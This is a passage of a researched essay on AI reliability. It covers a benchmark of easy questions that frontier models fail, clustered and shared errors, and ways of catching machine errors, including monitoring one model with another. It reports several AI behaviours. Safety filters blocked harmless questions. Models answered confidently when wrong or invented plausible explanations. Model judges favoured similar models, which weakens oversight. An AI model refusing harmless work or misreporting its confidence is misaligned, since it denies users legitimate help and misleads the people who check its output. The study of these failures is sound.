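These easy questions are atypical because they were selected for model failures. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd coming from such a capable system. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. Four people then tried each of the 315 remaining originals, and the researchers dropped a family if fewer than three of the four solved its original. A check for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys removed another 115 families.

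Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions. Each model attempted every question six times, without a calculator, web search or other tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. An audit by Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might be acceptable.

### One attempt and sixteen attempts

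Most tests measure a model's accuracy on a single attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest single-attempt accuracy, at 97.8%. Kelly and colleagues also report a much stricter score, the probability that a model makes no errors when it attempts each of the four questions in a family four times (sixteen attempts in all).

They estimate this from the six attempts they ran. If a model got c of the six right, the probability that four of them picked at random are all right is

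C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from c. Six right answers give a score of 1, five give 5/15 or one-third, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. The score for the family is the product of the scores for its four questions.

A single error therefore lowers the family score much more than it lowers single-attempt accuracy. A model that gets 23 of its 24 attempts in a family right has a single-attempt accuracy of 96% but a family score of 33%.

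GPT-6.2 Astra again had the highest strict score averaged over all the families, at 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single attempts, with 91.2%, but 29.4 points behind on the strict score, with 63.0%. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Opus's attempts, although the questions were harmless, and this lowered its strict score by 4.4 points.

Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often at least one of the sixteen attempts succeeds. The figure was between 98.5% and 100% for every model. They conclude that frontier models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability. But this measure is lenient, because one right answer to one question counts for the whole family. It can't show that a model can answer a question it got wrong every time.

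### Whether the errors are random

Schneier and Sanders described the errors of language models as scattered, and a failure rate of 2.2% on easy questions does sound like occasional bad luck. If it were, every attempt would have the same 2.2% chance of failing, and GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score would be

0.978^16 = 0.70

or 70%. The actual score was 92.4%, so the failures must gather on particular questions or in particular families.

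Astra's chance of answering the same question correctly in all four attempts was 97.5%, only slightly below its 97.8% for a single attempt. If the questions within a family were unrelated, its strict score would be 0.975^4, or 90.4%. Repeated failure on the same questions therefore explains most of the difference between 70% and 92.4%, and similarity within families explains only the last two points. The table gives both predictions for several models, calculated from their published scores.

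| Model | Right on one attempt | Strict score if all attempts were unrelated | Strict score if only questions were unrelated | Actual strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |

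Astra's published rates imply that it got about eleven questions wrong on all six attempts, which would account for roughly 66 of its 73 wrong answers. Weaker models varied more from run to run. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

A failure on one question is much less predictive of failures on the other three in its family. For the twelve best models, in 61–85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. The correlation between failures in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20.

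The test's design may explain some of this. The variants on the neon sign have new pictures and slightly different instructions, so a letter could be hard to read in one picture and clear in another. The researchers also excluded questions that their whole panel of models found easy, and narrowing the range of difficulty tends to weaken correlations.

Different models often failed the same question, which makes one model less useful for checking another. At least two models failed in 122 of the families, and in 83 of these a single question produced at least half of the failures. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three questions had 11 failed attempts in total. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the question most models failed followed the same logic as the rest and had a clear answer.

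The errors are therefore far from random, at least for the best models. A model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, and other models may well get it wrong too. But someone who has seen a model answer three similar questions correctly has little reason to expect it to get the fourth wrong.

### What people found hard

The people who tried the originals worked with pen and paper. They got 80.3% of the answers right and typically took a minute and a half per question. They got 90.8% right on the 136 originals that stayed in the test, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions people often missed. Even so, twelve of the 18 models were more accurate than that on single attempts.

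Nobody measured how reliably people answer whole families of questions. A person with an independent 9.2% chance of failing each attempt would complete sixteen attempts without an error only about a fifth of the time. People's errors presumably also cluster on particular questions, which would raise that figure, but it could still be well below Astra's 92.4%.

A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to the people rather than to faulty questions. On a question about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. On another, which required listing the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four missed a letter or added one.

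People and models tended to do badly on different skills. People were least accurate on questions about mathematics and following procedures (76%), where the models averaged 98%, and most accurate on questions about pictures (84%), where the models averaged 83%. Kelly and colleagues then ranked 19 narrower skills by people's accuracy and again by the models' accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean one exactly reversed the other. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

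The human ranking uses all 315 original questions, but the models' ranking uses only the 136 that the researchers kept. This difference probably matters little for the broad pattern, because the five models used to choose the 136 showed the same order of difficulty across all 315.

A bigger problem is that the researchers only used original questions that at least one model got wrong. Models are good at logic, so a logic question that one gets wrong may have to be unusually long or tricky, which also makes it harder for people. But a model may fail on an ordinary picture of overlapping objects. This selection could make the two rankings run in opposite directions even if people and models found the same everyday tasks difficult. The result shows that people would be poor guides to which of these questions models fail, but not that the two orders are reversed for easy questions in general.

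Models also did no better on original questions that all four people had solved (89% correct) than on those that only three had solved (93%). Four people are too few to measure difficulty well, though. If 90% of people can answer a question, at least one person in a group of four will still miss it about a third of the time.

### What the wrong answers looked like

To find the causes, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer for each question that each model failed. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual errors. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise and chose the same cause 84% of the time. Both judges were also among the models tested, and people only spot-checked the labels.

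The 73% also reflects which questions and models were included. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, and the two weakest models gave about a third of all the wrong answers. But strong models also had trouble with pictures. The nine best models had strict scores of 83–97% on families of text questions and 64–89% on families with pictures.

Many of the errors were small. In 40% of the cases Claude examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, although Gemini's figure was 32%. In 16% of the cases, the model had trouble with a partly hidden object, such as a key in a bunch on a ring. A person who counted seven keys instead of eight would be making much the same mistake. These failures look absurd mainly because the same models can do very difficult things. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about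 prime numbers.

In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question. It gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the detail that determined the answer, or it accepted a false premise. The people who named a real treaty for an event that never happened made a similar error, as do people who fall for the Moses illusion. In Reason's account of human error, people also fall back on what is familiar, so this is one of the most humanlike ways for a model to fail.

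Models used to get trick questions in text wrong more often than they do now. The Yale Review describes a word problem about a boy picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were rather small. In 2025 every model they tested did substantially worse on such altered problems. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on nine people. Its website used to say that this baseline was higher than every model's score, but the team has since crossed out the claim.

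The smallest models also made slips in simple text procedures, accounting for 111 of the 132 failures of this kind. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. These failures resemble Norman's slips, except that the model did not correct itself.

The models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in only 19% of their wrong answers by Claude's count, and 13% by Gemini's. Claude's figure was 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it's unclear whether a hedge from an Anthropic model is a useful sign of error.

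### What extra reasoning repaired

Kelly and colleagues ran all 18 models at low reasoning effort and again at the highest setting they tested. The table lists three models' strict scores, with the low-effort score first.

| Type of question | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and procedures | 57.2% → 98.3% | 55.1% → 97.5% | 85.5% → 93.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 88.9% → 88.9% | 63.1% → 83.7% | 88.9% → 83.7% |
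| Space and position | 72.3% → 90.1% | 67.9% → 73.1% | 50.4% → 62.4% |
| Pictures | 83.7% → 90.2% | 66.8% → 69.9% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

Extra reasoning nearly eliminated Astra's and Carbon's errors on mathematics and procedures, but helped much less with pictures. Hydrogen's score on pictures fell by 14 points, although some of the fall may be due to chance because there were only 51 families of this type. On average across the 18 models, extra reasoning raised scores by 28.5 points for following unusual constraints and 1.9 points for counting objects.

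Kelly and colleagues think that reasoning helps by catching slips in procedures. A model that writes out a word letter by letter has a chance to correct a skipped letter. But if it has misread a picture, further reasoning may build on the misreading.

A little reasoning often produced most of the improvement. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a strict score of 8.0% without reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

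### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to distinguish these two causes. It uses "hallucination" for any wrong answer given without expressing doubt, a broader meaning than the word has in speech recognition.

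Their test is to ask the question again in different words, with different instructions, and with different settings for how much chance affects the choice of words. None of these changes may add information. They then sort the original error into one of three types:

- If any version gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The knowledge was there and the model failed to use it. The name comes from research on the Moses illusion, in which people likewise have the knowledge but don't use it.
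- If every version gets a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". The knowledge is missing or out of reach.
- If no version gets the right answer but the model expresses doubt at least once, the researchers count the error as uncertainty and not as a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues tried this on factual questions with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. About 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were uncertainty. When the prompt told the models they could say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed. The added instruction therefore helped mostly when the models lacked the knowledge.

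The distinction also predicted which errors other methods could repair. Seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. Confabulations survive every rewording of the question, so they could be expected to be hard to repair. However, the methods received only the original question, and some of them don't use rewording at all.

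A single right answer among many rewordings is weak evidence of knowledge. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, and some of those answers could have been lucky guesses. Trying more rewordings can move an error from the confabulation category to the semantic illusion category but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat their count of confabulations as an upper limit.

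By this standard, a model that answers an elementary question correctly on some attempts but not others has the ability and uses it unreliably. The roughly eleven questions that GPT-6.2 Astra always failed are harder to classify. The other questions in their families can't show whether it has the ability, because they can differ in details and answer as well as wording. To find out, someone would have to show Astra the same pictures with the same questions reworded.

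## Anticipating and catching machine errors

Someone who sees a colleague solve a calculus problem will usually trust that colleague with arithmetic. People make the same kind of inference about machines, where it is less safe, and so they rely on a model for questions it gets wrong. Someone then has to catch the errors, and every method misses some.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a given question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements, on subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles.

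For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, they were consistent enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn the pattern. BERT predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

Some of these inferences failed badly. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, which raised people's expectations of its arithmetic, but it then got a short sum wrong. It also kept track of three football players who swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical question with different positions.

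Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with what eight models actually got right. If b is the probability that people gave to a right answer, the score for each question is:

b if the model is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

The score is the total divided by the highest possible total. α is the penalty for trusting a wrong answer relative to the penalty for doubting a right one. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) with α = 1 but the worst (0.379) with α = 99, a value that suits a user who wants to be 99% sure.

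The researchers conclude that when mistakes matter a lot, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. The ranking is uncertain, though, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the strictest setting (α = 99), on 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's predictions used in place of people's. The low scores are more informative than the ranking. At this setting the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, so 0.38 means that people would have given the models roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering questions they got wrong.

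These models are long out of date, as are those tested in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. They found that human judgements of difficulty were a poor guide to where models failed, and that models often attempted tasks beyond their ability instead of declining. The team later collected dozens of examples showing that these problems persisted in newer models from that year, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but the examples don't show how common the problems were.

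By 2026 the best models rarely failed the elementary questions in Google's test, but people would still have struggled to guess which ones they failed. Expert judgement can be a better guide to model errors. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, models were more accurate on the items that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The experts assessed each item on its merits, which is a different task from generalising from one earlier answer.

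Experience with a system does not necessarily correct people's expectations of it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence against this. In an experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people also overestimated how closely the choices GPT-4o made on a user's behalf would resemble human choices.

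*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) separates two things that affect how people react to a tool's uneven abilities: whether its limits lie where users expect, and how sure users are of where they lie. On this view, a tool with strange limits could still be manageable if its users knew them well. Conversely, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows that a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable.

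### Failures that draw no complaint

Developers who rely on users' complaints to find their models' failures may miss most of them. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong; 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed.

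When a failure was not visible in the conversation, the user had most often left. In other conversations, the model confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it, or it answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant and the mismatch went unmentioned. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test the answer and tend to know the subject.

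The 79% figure overstates how often people are fooled. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so no complaint could appear in a later one. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. A user who leaves without complaining may also have noticed the failure.

Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models fail in the same way by giving 2,000 of the one-message requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the great majority of failures were still invisible. This is good evidence that failures became rarer, but since no users replied to the new answers, it is weak evidence about whether people would notice the remaining failures.

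Claude assigned the failure labels, and GPT-5.4's labels matched 94% of them, although both models worked from the same summaries of the conversations.

### Proofreading

Hospitals have long relied on proofreading to catch recognition errors. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues followed 217 medical notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with a careful transcript of the recording.

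| | Recogniser's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Notes with any error | 209 | 129 | 92 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 | 32 | 17 |
| Omissions | 2,829 | 174 | 133 |
| Substitutions with no clear link to what was said | 574 | 31 | 12 |

Proofreading removed most of the errors, but the last two rows show a difference between the transcriptionists and the doctors. The transcriptionists reduced omissions and wild substitutions equally, by about 94%. They evidently worked with the recording, since they left a row of question marks where they could not make out a word. The doctors, who typically reviewed the text about a day after it came back, cut the remaining wild substitutions by 61% but the omissions by only 24%. The numbers at this stage are small, but readers usually can't notice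 a missing phrase the way they can notice a wrong one.

A doctor dictated an order for the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The recogniser dropped "PRN", leaving an order to give the drug every four hours. The shortened order is also a normal prescription, and nobody caught the omission before the note was signed.

Even people looking for errors miss many. Two trained annotators found 329 errors between them in a sample of 33 notes, but only 171 were marked by both. Most of the errors that only one annotator marked were minor changes to ordinary English words.

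Proofreading answers from a language model has the same weakness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent writing and citations could hide factual errors from human evaluators.

### Asking how sure the model is

A proofreader could concentrate on doubtful passages if the model identified them. In *SciPredict*, however, the models' confidence did not separate their right predictions from their wrong ones.

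Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found something similar in a much smaller test. Six models had to match three short answers about happiness to their authors, who were 17, 28 and 45. When the models saw only the answers, DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right and reported an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average confidence of 67%, so anyone choosing between the two by confidence would have picked the less accurate one. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. The test used only three texts and was designed to mislead, since the youngest author wrote the most formal one.

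Asking a model to explain itself is not much safer. Once given the right answers, one model gave stereotyping as a cause in 68 of its 114 explanations, though it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six models. Schneier and Sanders accept that making a model double-check its work can prevent some errors, but they warn that the model may also invent a plausible explanation for an absurd answer.

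### Asking again

Running a model again on the same input exposes errors that vary from run to run. Researchers found many of Whisper's invented sentences by running it twice on the same audio. Repetition doesn't expose an error that recurs every time, and agreement between runs can then give false reassurance.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used answers that 53 graduate students collected by asking models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but when it reached 80% agreement, it was wrong only 36% of the time. Shuffling the options showed that part of the consistency came from a preference for options in certain positions.

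GPT-4.1 is an older model, and these questions were hard for it, but stable errors are also a problem for frontier models. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's wrong answers on the elementary questions were on questions it failed every time.

Rewording the question can correct some of these errors, as it did for most of Llama's and Gemma's in the previous section. But a simple vote among the answers would often have kept the error, because usually only a small share of the rewordings produced the right answer. Disagreement among the answers is more useful as a warning that someone should review the question.

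A stricter version is to ask about a claim and its opposite. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a checker can detect this without knowing any arithmetic. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is wrong but consistent, so this check misses the error. Contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers.

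### Asking a second model

A second system can catch errors that the first makes every time, provided it does not make them too. Suppose two systems each judge 10,000 statements true or false, and each is wrong on 5% of them. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the statements, so 25 errors go undetected. If the second system is also wrong on half of the first one's 500 errors, 250 go undetected, ten times as many, even though each system is as accurate as before.

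Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, a correlation of about 0.47 raises the result from 0.25% to 2.5%.

When there are more than two possible answers, two systems can both be wrong and still disagree, which would alert a checker. But language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies.

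Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with 130 models. They adapted error consistency so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. When models judged other models' answers without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a much smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

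Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Nine models voting together were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong about 9% of the time.

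The same calculation gave human annotators about 5.8 effective votes on these sentences. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 annotators had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.

Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted that all of them fail together on only about 2% of problems, so studying pairs can underestimate how often a whole group fails. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few faulty answer keys would change it noticeably.

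A checker from a different developer may catch few more errors than one from the same developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with classifiers that read the internal numbers of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate matters as well as the correlation, so a very different checker that is often wrong may be no improvement.

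### Going back to the source

The checks described so far examine only what a model has written. Comparing it with the original recording, document or data can reveal errors that every reader and every model would otherwise accept. To make reference transcripts for Zhou and colleagues, assistants played each dictation repeatedly at different speeds and looked up inaudible parts of medication orders in the patient's medication list.

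The same principle explains why correcting a transcript without the audio damaged much more good text than correcting it with the audio. It also explains why it mattered that one medical transcription tool erased its recordings.

The source to check a language model's answer against may be the user's own request. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort the failures of 83 models on 35 sets of tasks into 17 types. Leaving out something the task required was the second most common type, after faulty logic, though researchers have paid it little attention. An answer with such an omission can be accurate in every sentence, so a checker will find the gap only by going through the request point by point.

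Going back to the source takes time and helps only a checker who understands it. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tamil mother who tells departing guests to wet their hands and go, meaning that they should stay and eat. None of the five models tested interpreted the phrase correctly, and a literal translation would read smoothly to anyone who did not know the custom. Automatic measures of translation quality can miss such errors too.

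People also hear what they expect to hear, so a person who reads the transcript first may be more likely to mishear the recording in ways that match the transcript's errors. Checking everything is rarely practical. Software can select passages for people to check, but it will miss some errors, as the detectors in the HALAS tests did.

### Human-like errors or new checks

Schneier and Sanders propose two remedies, making machine errors more like human ones and creating new checks. The first is attractive because copyeditors, auditors and other existing safeguards would then work on machine errors too.

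An error can resemble a human one in its form or in where it occurs. On the grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, models already made errors of a familiar form, but the puzzles people found hard were a poor guide to which ones the models would fail. Schneier and Sanders suggest penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily, which would mostly change the form of the errors. This could make a model's output harder to check if the model learned to avoid strange words like "oxyconosol" without learning the right ones.

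They compare this training to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's approval of a model's answers shapes its later behaviour. This feedback can discourage only the errors people notice, and Potts and Sudhof's longer conversations suggest that people don't comment on many errors.

Users would benefit if machine errors occurred in more predictable places. Vafa and colleagues defined the best model as the one whose successes people can predict most reliably, which may not be the most accurate. They suggested interfaces that show users where a model performs well, but did not test any.

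New checks are the more promising remedy for now, because several already work on particular errors. They work best when the checker has information the model lacked or did not use, such as the recording. Repeating a question or adding a similar model is easy but adds little new information. Schneier and Sanders would also restrict AI decision-making to applications that suit the systems' abilities, which is sensible where no good check exists.

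The table matches common errors with the checks most likely to catch or miss them.

| Error | Likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Odd wrong word ("the father of the bribe") | Proofreading | Word error rate, which counts it like any other error |
| Plausible wrong word ("oxycontin") | Listening to the recording | Proofreading, correction without the audio |
| Omission (the missing "PRN") | Comparison with the recording or request | Proofreading |
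| Invented speech over silence | A voice detector, listening to the recording | Proofreading, if the words are ordinary |
| Answer that changes from run to run | Repeating the question | A single attempt |
| Same wrong answer every time | An outside source, sometimes rewording | Repeating the question, stated confidence |
| Error that many models share | An outside source, a knowledgeable person | A second model, a panel of models |
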